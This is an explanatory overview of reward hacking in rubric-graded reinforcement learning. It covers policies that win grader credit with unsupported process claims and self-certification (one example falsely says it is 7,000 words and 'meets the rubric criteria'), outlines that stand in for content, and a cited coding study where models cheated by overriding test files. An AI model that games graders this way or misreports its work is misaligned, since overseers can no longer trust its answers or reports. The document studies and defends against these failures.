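# Claiming to meet a rubric criterion instead of meeting it: unsupported claims in rubric-graded AI training

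## How rubric grading works and how a bare claim can earn credit

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. This works best when a computer can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with a known solution or by running a program's tests. There is no such check for medical advice or a literature review, where many different answers could be good and a poor one can fall short in several ways at once.

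For such open-ended tasks, developers often use a second language model to score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are usually weighted. The model being trained is called the policy, and the scoring model is called the grader (many papers call it a judge or a verifier). A policy can write that it considered the edge cases or verified the sources, do neither, and still earn the credit if the grader accepts the claim without checking it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure.

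An older way to score open-ended answers is to train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that such models need many comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting. They had a strong model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, based on a reference answer. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, their best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a grader's unaided rating from 1 to 10.

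Rubric rewards have since spread. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers their use on tasks with no checkable answer and in mathematics, where a right-or-wrong score does not measure the reasoning. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, but note that the documentation is often partial.

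### From criteria to a reward

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, print part of a rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points if it "explicitly states" that pure water has a pH of 7 only at a certain temperature and a different one when warmer or colder. It earns 9 if it "mentions" that the self-ionisation of water absorbs heat, and 4 if it notes that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. The grader marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the sum of the weights of the met criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

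$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $g_j$ is the grader's mark. On those three criteria alone, an answer that met the 10-point and 9-point criteria but missed the third would score 19/23, or about 0.83.

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. A HealthBench rubric on neck pain from phone use takes off 5 points if the answer doesn't advise seeking professional help should symptoms such as numbness develop. Since the denominator counts only positive weights, a bad enough answer can score below zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) keep the reward between 0 and 1 by also giving credit for each fault an answer avoids and dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Both methods divide because rubrics differ in length and weights,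 and Gunjal and colleagues normalise so that rewards stay comparable across questions.

In the formula, the answer affects the reward only through the marks $g_j$. If the grader marks an unmet criterion as met, the reward includes that criterion's full weight, and no later step removes it.

### Groups and advantages

A popular algorithm for training on rubric rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shan and Shao trace to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project on mathematical reasoning. For each question the policy writes several answers: sixteen in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, eight in those of Wang and colleagues. The grader scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of its group, in the standard version divided by the group's standard deviation:

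$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Some other algorithms need a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead takes its baseline from the group's own scores, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

Each reward is therefore compared only with the others in its group, so a reward of 0.6 produces a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.4 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.8. The policy receives the grader's verdict as one number for the whole answer, and Wang and colleagues point out that this number does not directly identify which of the policy's decisions earned it. If an answer has nine useful sentences and one empty one, a positive advantage reinforces all ten.

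Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and mentions a proposal to remove it for that reason. Removing it changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, and makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

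### One medication question, three answers

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. The rubric has two criteria: "gives dosing advice", worth 6 points, and "checks for drug interactions", worth 4. (Real rubrics are usually longer.) The policy writes three answers with the same dosing advice. Answer A adds that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. Answer B adds only the sentence "I have checked for interactions." Answer C doesn't mention interactions.

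A should get all 10 points and C should get 6. The open question is what the grader does with B.

| Answer | Reward if the grader credits B's claim | Advantage | Reward if it does not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: names the interaction | 1.0 | +0.133 | 1.0 | +0.267 |
| B: "I have checked for interactions" | 1.0 | +0.133 | 0.6 | −0.133 |
| C: nothing on interactions | 0.6 | −0.267 | 0.6 | −0.133 |

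With the credit, the three rewards average 0.867, and B's advantage is 1.0 − 0.867 = +0.133. Without it, they average 0.733, and B's advantage is 0.6 − 0.733 = −0.133. So a single mark by the grader decides whether training pushes the policy towards writing that sentence or away from it. (Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.19 in both cases, would give +0.71 and −0.71.) In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) report the same reversal in groups of answers they recorded from training, where removing one undeserved award could flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

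The undeserved award also distorts the training signal for the other two answers. A's advantage halves, from +0.267 to +0.133, so training reinforces its warning about bleeding less than it should, and only as much as B's empty sentence. C's penalty doubles, although C makes no misleading claim about interactions.

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues and of Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy is given the question during reinforcement learning but not the rubric, so it can learn that a sentence earns credit only by writing it. B's sentence is easy to come across and repeat because it fits any pair of drugs unchanged. To write A, the policy has to produce the correct interaction for the pair in question, which it will sometimes get wrong. If the grader credits both, the bare claim is probably the more reliable way to earn the 4 points.

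Nor does the problem correct itself once the habit has spread. When every answer in a group contains the dosing advice and the credited sentence, all the rewards are 1.0 and all the advantages are zero, and the rubric no longer gives training any reason to prefer the warning to the claim. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of saturation in one of their runs on science questions, where by step 600 all eight answers had full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups. (Length penalties and other reward terms could still separate such answers.)

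### Claims of process, self-certification and outlines

B's sentence is a claim of process, which is a statement in an answer that the model did some piece of work. It is easy to confuse with self-certification, which is a statement that the answer itself is complete, correct or compliant, made in place of demonstrating it. "This response covers dosing and interactions in full" would be self-certification, and a careful grader can refute it by reading the answer and seeing that the interactions are missing. The grader cannot refute "I have checked" in this way, because it refers to work done, if at all, before or during the writing.

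Some claims assert both an act and a result. Shan and Shao describe policies that learn to parrot a rubric's keywords, and their example is "I have ensured safety".

An outline uses the words of the criterion to list what an answer should contain ("Interactions: name the drugs that interact with ibuprofen and explain the risk"), without supplying that content or claiming to have supplied it. Wang and colleagues show a case from late in a training run, on the question of why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation. The policy wrote instructions to discuss performance and provide a quantitative example but followed neither, and the grader awarded 30 points out of 30. Their stricter grading prompt treats unsupported self-certification and the unexecuted answer plan as separate types of reward hacking. It also instructs the grader not to penalise an outline if the promised content comes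 later in the answer, which is sensible because many good answers open with a plan.

### Process criteria and content criteria

Whether a bare claim earns credit depends partly on how the criterion is worded. "Checks for drug interactions" is a process criterion, which requires an activity. A content criterion, such as "States that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding", requires something a reader can find in the answer. Fan and Yoon give another example from medical advice. Under the wording "considers the patient's location", an answer that merely notes regional differences keeps earning credit. Changing the wording to "asks for the patient's location" means the answer has to contain that question.

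Read literally, the process wording favours the wrong answer in the medication example. B's sentence repeats "checks for drug interactions" almost word for word. Answer A gives a warning but doesn't mention checking anything, so the grader has to infer the check from the warning. Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be self-contained, so that a person or a grader can assess it in isolation. A process criterion is hard to assess that way when the answer is only text, because the process happens outside the text.

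Better wording does not make a grader reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues found graders that inferred a required statement from context and gave credit for it, even though the answer never made it. Fan and Yoon use the term "Vacuous Credit" for credit given for absent information or actions. With a content criterion, though, anyone can check the answer and show that the grader was wrong.

### Unsupported claims, false claims and the missing record

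A claim is unsupported if neither the answer nor any available record shows evidence for it. It may still be true. The policy that wrote B may have worked through the interaction in reasoning that the grader never saw and left the result out of the answer, or it may not have worked through it at all. The text of B is the same in both cases. A claim of process is false if the work did not happen, so calling B's claim false requires knowing that the policy did not do the work.

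An answer can also supply the required content but get it wrong. Suppose a fourth answer, D, contains the sentence "I have checked, and ibuprofen is safe with warfarin." D is worse than B for the person with the sore knee, but it at least contains a finding that someone can look up and correct. Fan and Yoon's grader separates these failures by giving separate scores for satisfaction (whether the answer correctly fulfils the requirement), coverage (whether the required information or action is present) and support (whether the evidence backs it). The criterion earns only the lowest of the three scores. In their example, an answer with an incorrect sample size covers the requested information but still fails a criterion that requires the correct value. D fails on satisfaction in the same way, whereas B fails on coverage.

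A grader can therefore refuse B the 4 points without deciding whether the claim is true. It only has to find that the interaction is missing. Penalising B for dishonesty would be much harder, because the grader would have to know what the policy did before writing the sentence.

A grader usually cannot tell from a text-only answer whether the policy made the checks it claims. The training-time grader of Wang and colleagues receives the conversation, including the answer, and a numbered list of criteria with their weights. It is told to return true or false for each criterion, without explanations. Nothing in that input shows what the policy checked, and the grader cannot ask follow-up questions. An agent that searches the web or runs code leaves a record of its tool calls and their results, and a grader with access to that record can compare the claim with it. When the answer is only text,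 the best evidence of a check is a statement in the answer of what the check found.

The people who run the training also have trouble telling whether an answer deserves its score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a grader's score as the answer's true quality plus the grader's biases plus noise, and lists a preference for self-certification among the biases found in earlier work. In ordinary training nobody observes the true quality separately, so a rising reward may come from better answers or from more sentences like B's.

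## Science answers that say they meet the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues compared ways of preparing a small model for rubric training. They found unsupported claims in one run's answers and regraded those answers to measure how much of the run's reward came from the claims.

### The questions and the grader

The questions come from the science part of *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics written by language models. Several models each draft criteria while looking at a reference answer, so that the criteria fit the question, and a merging step removes duplicates and settles conflicts between their lists. A model then examines two high-scoring answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. In one of the paper's examples, "Is the code correct?" becomes a question about whether the code handles an edge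 case with O(n) complexity, meaning its running time grows only in proportion to the input.

Harder criteria help separate good answers from very good ones, but they are also more difficult to check. For example, if an answer includes a short claim that its code runs in linear time, the grader has to analyse the code to verify it.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 28,918 of the science questions and kept 500 for testing. The grader was the larger Qwen3-32B. The grader's true-or-false prompt gives no guidance on claims that an answer makes about itself. All the science criteria have positive weights, so rewards range from 0 to 1.

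### Two warm starts

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model already writes, and a small model rarely writes one that scores well on a hard rubric. Developers therefore often train the small model with a stronger model's help first, a stage called a warm start. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of warm start, both with Qwen2.5-32B as the teacher.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher had the rubric and its weights when it wrote four answers to each question. It was instructed to maximise the total score and not to mention the rubric, points or scoring. The policy was given only the question and learned to reproduce the teacher's answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word).

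In on-policy distillation, the policy writes the answer itself. At each position the teacher, again with the rubric in view, reads what the policy has written so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then moves the policy's own probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

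Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the rubric and $y_{<t}$ the policy's answer up to position $t$. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the teacher's. Wang and colleagues compute it over the teacher's 256 most probable tokens. Only the teacher is given the rubric, and it never writes a whole answer for the policy to copy.

After either warm start, the policy went through reinforcement learning with the same settings, and Qwen3-32B's scores served as the reward.

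### An answer that announces its derivation

One question asks for a Boltzmann distribution and its partition function under a minimum-separation constraint. A Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system at a given temperature. The partition function is a sum over the allowed arrangements, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The constraint rules out arrangements in which two occupied positions are too close together.

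After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy that started from SFT described an answer instead of giving one, and the grader gave the response 1.000. The policy wrote that a combinatorial count comes first, that the partition function follows, and that the final distribution "is derived". It also wrote that the answer is "at least 7000 words long", that the argument is factual, that each section has a clear label, and that the response "meets the rubric criteria".

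The claim about length is almost certainly false, as a word count would have shown. Seven thousand English words usually come to about 9,000 tokens, but the grader's context had room for only 8,192, including the question and the rubric.

The policy that started from distillation wrote out the partition function:

$$Z = \sum_{\{n_i\}} e^{-\beta \sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i \epsilon_i}$$

It restricted the sum to configurations where $i_{k+1} - i_k > D$, so that neighbouring occupied positions are more than $D$ apart, and gave the probability of a configuration as $e^{-\beta E}/Z$. The grader gave this answer 0.648. Full marks might have been too generous, since stating formulas isn't the same as deriving them, but an answer that merely describes a derivation shouldn't beat it by 0.352. (The two answers come from separate runs, so training never compared them with each other.)

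### How much of the reward depended on claims

To see how common such answers had become, Wang and colleagues searched the training answers for mentions of the rubric and for statements about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. Qwen3-32B then regraded the flagged answers under revised instructions not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. Answers without flagged phrases kept their original scores.

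| At step 600 | SFT start | Distillation start |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Mean score, original grading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mean score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The two runs have similar original scores, with a gap of 0.064, so someone watching only the reward would have had little reason to worry about either. Regrading widens the gap to 0.485.

The SFT figures cover 4,096 answers, of which the search flagged 3,082. Only the flagged answers could change score, so they must have lost about 0.57 each on average. That is a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1, and it means the typical flagged answer had got most of its score from claims it didn't support.

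Nearly all of the fall came from the new grading instructions, which lowered the mean from 0.8297 to 0.4224. The check on the quotations lowered it only a little further, to 0.4040. The grader was the same model throughout, so it could evidently distinguish many bare claims from real content when instructed to. The figures don't show whether a sentence of warning alone would have been enough, because the revised prompt also required the grader to look for a quotation, whereas the original required only true or false without explanation. Having to find a quotation may have changed many marks before any quotation was checked.

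The saturated groups described earlier, 41.2% of the total, come from this SFT run. They cover about 211 of 512 questions, or 1,688 answers with full credit. Only 1,014 answers in the whole sample contained no flagged phrases, so at least 674 of the full-credit answers contained one or more.

Keyword matching misses claims in unusual wording and can flag an honest answer that happens to describe its own structure. It also makes the comparison between the runs less even than it appears in the table. Only 1.7% of the answers in the distillation run received the stricter grading, so the 0.889 comes almost entirely from the original, more lenient grading. If the policy in that run had found a shortcut without telltale phrases, keyword matching would have missed it.

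### The shortcut-aware grading prompt

For the final test on held-out questions, Wang and colleagues dropped the keyword search and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade every answer with a "shortcut-aware" prompt. They print this prompt in full but only describe the one for Qwen3-32B.

The prompt begins by telling the grader to treat everything in the conversation as untrusted quoted material, so that an answer cannot issue instructions about its own score. For each criterion the grader then makes two judgements: whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether the answer still supports it once shortcuts are left out. The prompt names five types of shortcut:

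- addressing the grader, for example by mentioning the rubric or the score;
- unsupported self-certification, which here includes claims that the answer is long enough;
- an unexecuted answer plan, like the outline on solid-state drives;
- copying the criterion's words or keywords without the explanation or calculation it requires;
- repetition or padding that makes the answer appear to cover more.

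The Boltzmann answer fits at least the first two. A process claim such as "I checked the units" has no entry of its own, and the closest entry is self-certification. If the criterion is "checks the units", the grader still has to decide whether that sentence provides the substance the criterion asks for.

When the support for a criterion is in a particular line, the grader must quote it exactly, including capitals, punctuation and spacing, and give the line number. A script then compares the quotation with that line and rejects paraphrases. For criteria that concern the whole answer, such as its organisation, the grader can declare the whole response as evidence and omit the quotation, so the script has nothing to check.

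The prompt limits when the grader can take credit away. The grader must classify the whole answer as free of shortcuts, ambiguous or a confirmed case. It can remove credit for a positive criterion only in a confirmed case, with high confidence, and only if it lists that criterion as affected. A sentence claiming that the answer meets the rubric doesn't cancel real evidence elsewhere in the answer. For criteria with negative weights, the grader must keep the penalty even if the fault also looks like gaming.

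It also lists things not to penalise as shortcuts: headings, summaries, completed derivations, advice in the imperative, ordinary mistakes, weak prose and hallucinations (statements that a model has made up). These exclusions are reasonable in a prompt meant to measure empty compliance, and an answer with an invented melting point can still fail a criterion that asks for the correct one. But a policy could avoid a penalty under this prompt by inventing the evidence it lacks, and the invented sentence would pass the quotation check.

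*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GRPO and a rubric grader, then used GPT-5.4 to extract and check the factual claims in its answers. The average number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share judged false rose from 30.5% to 45.1%. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5.4 relied on its own medical knowledge without searching the web.

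On Wang and colleagues' held-out science questions, shortcut-aware grading gives a much milder picture of the SFT run than the training answers do.

| Shortcut-aware score, held-out science questions | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a warm start | 0.620 | 0.651 |
| SFT only | 0.606 | 0.682 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.682 | 0.815 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.735 | 0.829 |

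The distillation start still scores higher, but by only 0.014 for the 7B policy. Reinforcement learning after SFT also improved both policies' scores, which is hard to reconcile with a policy losing more than half its score on regrading. The two measurements used different graders, questions and sampling settings, and possibly different training checkpoints. GPT-4o-mini also needed a confirmed case before it could remove credit. The fall to 0.404 is therefore best read as a measurement of one batch of training answers at step 600. It doesn't show that every policy with an SFT start loses half its score.

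### Outlines in place of claims

Wang and colleagues also ran the SFT pipeline with a different teacher prompt, in which they asked the teacher to write a complete answer using the rubric but didn't tell it to maximise the score. During reinforcement learning, the policy drifted into a different shortcut, increasingly writing instructions for an answer.

The solid-state drive outline that earned 30 out of 30 points was written after 896 steps of this run. It has some content, since it calls for an example in which 100,000 writes shorten a drive's life by 10% and a final answer stating that modern drives don't need defragmentation. A reader could find that conclusion in the instructions, so a lenient grader had some excuse for crediting it, but not for giving full marks.

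The detection rule for this run flagged any answer with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 it flagged 42.6% of answers, although Wang and colleagues note that it can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice. When Qwen3-32B regraded the answers and required evidence that the requested content was present, the mean score fell from 0.677 to 0.362. When training started with distillation, the rule flagged few answers and regrading hardly changed the scores.

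So changing the teacher's instructions changed the form of the shortcut but didn't remove it. A filter that looked for the word "rubric" or for claims of correctness could have passed this second policy. The reward grader was no better at detecting missing content than before.

### Did the policy learn the habit from its teacher?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the claims began in the SFT data. A teacher trying to maximise a rubric score may add claims that they meet the rubric to otherwise substantive answers. The policy learns to imitate these claims, and reinforcement learning then strengthens them because the grader wrongly counts them as evidence.

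The teacher was told not to mention the rubric, but it could still write that its answer was complete and clearly labelled without doing so. Models also don't always follow such instructions. Rezaei and colleagues gave their teachers a rubric and told them to address the criteria without referring to them, but 70% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 73% of Qwen3-8B's still referred to the rubric in the reasoning before the final answer. Without a rubric in the prompt, the rate was below 1%. These references were in private reasoning on medical questions, so they don't show that the same thing happens in finished science answers.

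The wording of the Boltzmann answer also suggests that the policy may have picked up rubric vocabulary from its teacher. The policy was never shown a rubric, yet it wrote that "the response" meets "the rubric criteria", and RubricHub's criteria typically begin with "The response". But Qwen2.5 could also have learned such language in its original training, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work showing that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours already present after that stage.

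*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a much cleaner test of the same idea in coding. It gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or cheat on by editing the puzzle or its test file. The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, sometimes cheated unprompted when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every teacher answer that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the SFT data were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but after SFT on this data and then reinforcement learning, it cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheats before SFT and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero.

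The teacher's examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without SFT, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. This fits the way a new teacher prompt turned claims into outlines. But the teacher's examples can't fully explain the cheating, because Qwen2.5-3B reached a cheating rate of about 60% without a teacher, and it is one of the two models that Wang and colleagues trained on science questions.

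Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the teacher's own answers contain rubric claims, or how many such claims appear when the policy gets reinforcement learning without a warm start. Those two counts would go a long way towards settling the matter for rubric claims. Rezaei and colleagues trained the same small Qwen2.5 models on RubricHub's science questions with plain GRPO, but didn't count self-certifications. Scores rose, and the answers became much longer than those of the models they trained by distillation, without scoring consistently higher. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work by He and colleagues in which models produced verbose self-evaluations that fooled rubric graders, so the habit isn't unique to this pipeline.

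It is also not clear why distillation should protect a policy. If the teacher tends to end its answers by saying they meet the rubric, it will assign a high probability to the same statement at the end of the policy's answer, and the policy will learn to make it. Because of this risk, Rezaei and colleagues excluded the teacher's private reasoning from their distillation, so that the policy wouldn't learn to refer to criteria it couldn't see. However, *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that in tests on TauBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, leaks of the teacher's hidden information did not become more common as training went on. Wang and colleagues say only that distillation "may reduce" the transfer of claims.

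Another possibility is that SFT made honest improvement harder. On the HealthBench questions, Wang and colleagues found that the 3B policy varied its wording less after SFT than after distillation, and gained less from later rewards. A policy with little room to improve its content might rely on claims because they are the easiest remaining way to raise its score. This is speculation, since they didn't test whether variety in wording and claims are connected.

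If the empty claims come from the teacher's answers, the natural remedy is to clean those answers, but the result depends on the filter. Li and colleagues select SFT data by keeping the answer with the highest rubric score for each question. If the grader credits empty claims, this filter would let through answers that contain them and might even favour those answers, much as the test in *Countdown-Code* let the cheats through.

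### Stricter grading only after the fact

All the policies in *OPD Before RL* have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues chose the Qwen3-32B grader partly for speed. They expect that a better grader could change which behaviours training reinforces. Results from Rezaei and colleagues partly support this. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training grader raised Qwen2.5-7B's best science score, as judged by GPT-5.4, from 36.3% to 39.2%. That score measures the overall quality of the answers, so it can't be used to tell whether empty claims became less common.

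The stricter grading in *OPD Before RL* was also used only to measure answers the policies had already written, so the policies could not adapt to it. A policy rewarded under the quotation rule might learn to supply the missing derivations, or to write sentences that look like evidence when quoted. Fan and Yoon put checks for missing content and support into the training reward itself, in experiments that include medical questions.

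## Medical answers credited for information they leave out

One of Fan and Yoon's examples is a question about a stent, a small tube that holds open a vessel or duct in the body. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer remarks that guidelines differ by region but doesn't ask for the patient's region or give advice specific to it. The grader still marks the criterion as met.

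Unlike answer B in the medication example ("I have checked for interactions"), the stent answer doesn't claim that anyone checked anything. But the grader makes the same error in both cases. The answer touches on the subject of the criterion, and the grader gives credit for the part that is missing. Fan and Yoon's term Vacuous Credit covers both. To write this formally, let $s_k$ be the grader's score for criterion $k$, between 0 and 1, and let $c_k$ be 1 if the answer contains the required information or action and 0 if it doesn't.

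$$V_k = s_k\,(1 - c_k)$$

$V_k$ is high only when the grader gives a high score for information the answer leaves out. If the grader credits answer B, then $s_k = 1$ and $c_k = 0$, so all 4 points for interactions are vacuous. Answer D wrongly states that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, so a grader that accepts it makes an ordinary factual mistake, with $c_k = 1$ and $V_k = 0$.

When Fan and Yoon trained policies against a fixed rubric and grader, the training reward rose while a panel of three stronger graders, counting only unanimous verdicts, scored the answers lower. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives independent evidence of such a split in Qwen3-4B, trained on RubricHub's medical questions. The model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0.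 Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in verbose text.

Scores like these can diverge for several reasons, including long-winded answers. To test whether graders give credit for missing content, Fan and Yoon removed content from the answers and graded them again.

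### The deletion test

They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and deleted the information or action that the criterion required. As a control, they deleted generic statements instead.

| Awards kept after deletion | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Required content deleted | 82.0% | 69.8% |
| Generic statements deleted | 93.1% | 95.0% |

A perfect grader would keep almost none of its awards when the required content is deleted (top row) and almost all of them in the control (bottom row). In the control, GPT-4o-mini lost 6.9% of its awards and GPT-5.4-mini lost 5.0%, merely because the answers had been cut and graded again. Deleting the required content raised these losses by only 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and by 25.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini. Both graders therefore respond to the required content, but most of their awards don't depend on it.

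The test works only if the deletions are complete, which is hard to achieve. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove every trace of a chosen fact from clinical notes. A panel of models approved only 71 of the 126 attempts. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If the same share of Fan and Yoon's deletions had failed, and the graders had rightly kept credit in every such case, GPT-5.4-mini would still have kept about 46% of the remaining awards and GPT-4o-mini about 68%. Incomplete deletion therefore probably can't explain the whole result.

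*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a similar test with a different grader. It edits the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measures the change in total rubric reward. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3. Naming just the topic did not raise the reward (−0.4), so the added text needed at least a specific term to gain credit. These figures are less direct evidence of Vacuous Credit, because one recommendation may carry little weight in a long rubric even when the grader marks it correctly.

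### Why missing content is hard to see

Fox and colleagues studied graders that check notes drafted by AI scribes, programs that listen to medical consultations and write them up. They made pairs of notes, one sound and the other flawed by a single omitted fact or a single added or altered statement. They measured how often a grader scored the flawed note lower, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight grader designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

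Their explanation is that an omission gives the grader no text to point at. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests models on finding passages removed from documents, supports this, since models did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap. A grader used in training can't have such placeholders, because nobody knows in advance where the gaps in a policy's answer will be.

For the clinical notes, Fox and colleagues tried two methods that list the facts from the consultation and check the note for each one. Both beat the ordinary graders. The better one caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight ordinary designs.

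Even with a list of things to look for, which a rubric also supplies, the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes, and both methods failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere. The stent answer poses a related difficulty because its remark about regional guidelines is close enough to the patient's location to be mistaken for what the rubric required. Mahmoud and colleagues list this as a type of grader error, in which the grader checks only that the answer is on the right topic.

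More detailed instructions don't necessarily help graders notice omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important. The graders' AUC, the probability of scoring a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. With finer scales and worked examples, the graders called many more answers incomplete but weren't much better at identifying the incomplete ones. However, most of these graders had to work out for themselves what was missing, which is harder than looking for an item that a rubric names.

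### Credit as the lowest of three scores

Fan and Yoon's remedy starts with the rule that a criterion earns only the lowest of its satisfaction, coverage and support scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_k = \min\big(u_k^{\text{sat}},\ u_k^{\text{cov}},\ u_k^{\text{sup}}\big)$$

The grading prompt tells the grader to give zero coverage when the required content is missing. It also says that topical overlap, confidence and an intention to act don't show that an answer meets a requirement. Under that wording, the stent answer would get no credit, and neither would an answer that promises to ask about location later. For criteria that describe faults, the three scores measure how well the answer avoids the fault, so the lowest score is again the strictest.

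Here is how the rule could work on the 4-point criterion "checks for drug interactions", with invented scores from a grader that B's sentence has partly taken in:

| Answer | Satisfaction | Coverage | Support | Credit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warns of bleeding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B: "I have checked for interactions" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C: nothing on interactions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
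| D: "I have checked, and ibuprofen is safe" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rule took the average instead, B would get 0.5 and earn 2 of the 4 points. With the minimum, a confident tone can't make up for missing content, and B gets the same rubric score as C, 0.6.

The minimum alone gives D the same 0.6 as C, although D's advice could do real harm. To separate them, the grader can also score how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, including claims the rubric doesn't ask about, and cap the rubric reward at that score. If D's overall support is 0.3, its score drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The cap has no effect when overall support is higher than the rubric score, so B would lose nothing further if the grader gave its mostly sound text a support score of 0.8. The grader also rates relevance, coherence and concision, and these ratings scale the reward, so padding lowers it.

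These scores give limited protection because one model produces them all in one reading. Because "checks for drug interactions" is a process criterion, a grader could still decide that B's sentence reports the required action and give it full coverage. If its other scores are also high, the minimum is high too. Fan and Yoon's training grader on HealthBench was GPT-5.4-mini, the same model that kept 69.8% of its awards in the deletion test. The new prompt is more precise, but the model may still misjudge what is present.

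### A small model that reads only the answer

Part of the training reward therefore comes from multiple-choice questions instead of a grader's opinion. Fan and Yoon wrote the questions about facts in the reference answers, with four options each. A small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, must answer them using only the policy's answer, so it has to guess if the policy left the fact out. A script checks the chosen letter, and the result counts toward the reward with a coefficient of 0.3, compared with 1 for the rubric.

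One question comes from a request to rewrite a message for patients. The rewritten message had to recommend a re-check if the patient didn't improve "within another 2-3 days". The reader has to pick the period it gives, and the wrong options include 24–48 hours and 5–7 days. A message that only promised appropriate follow-up advice wouldn't help the reader choose.

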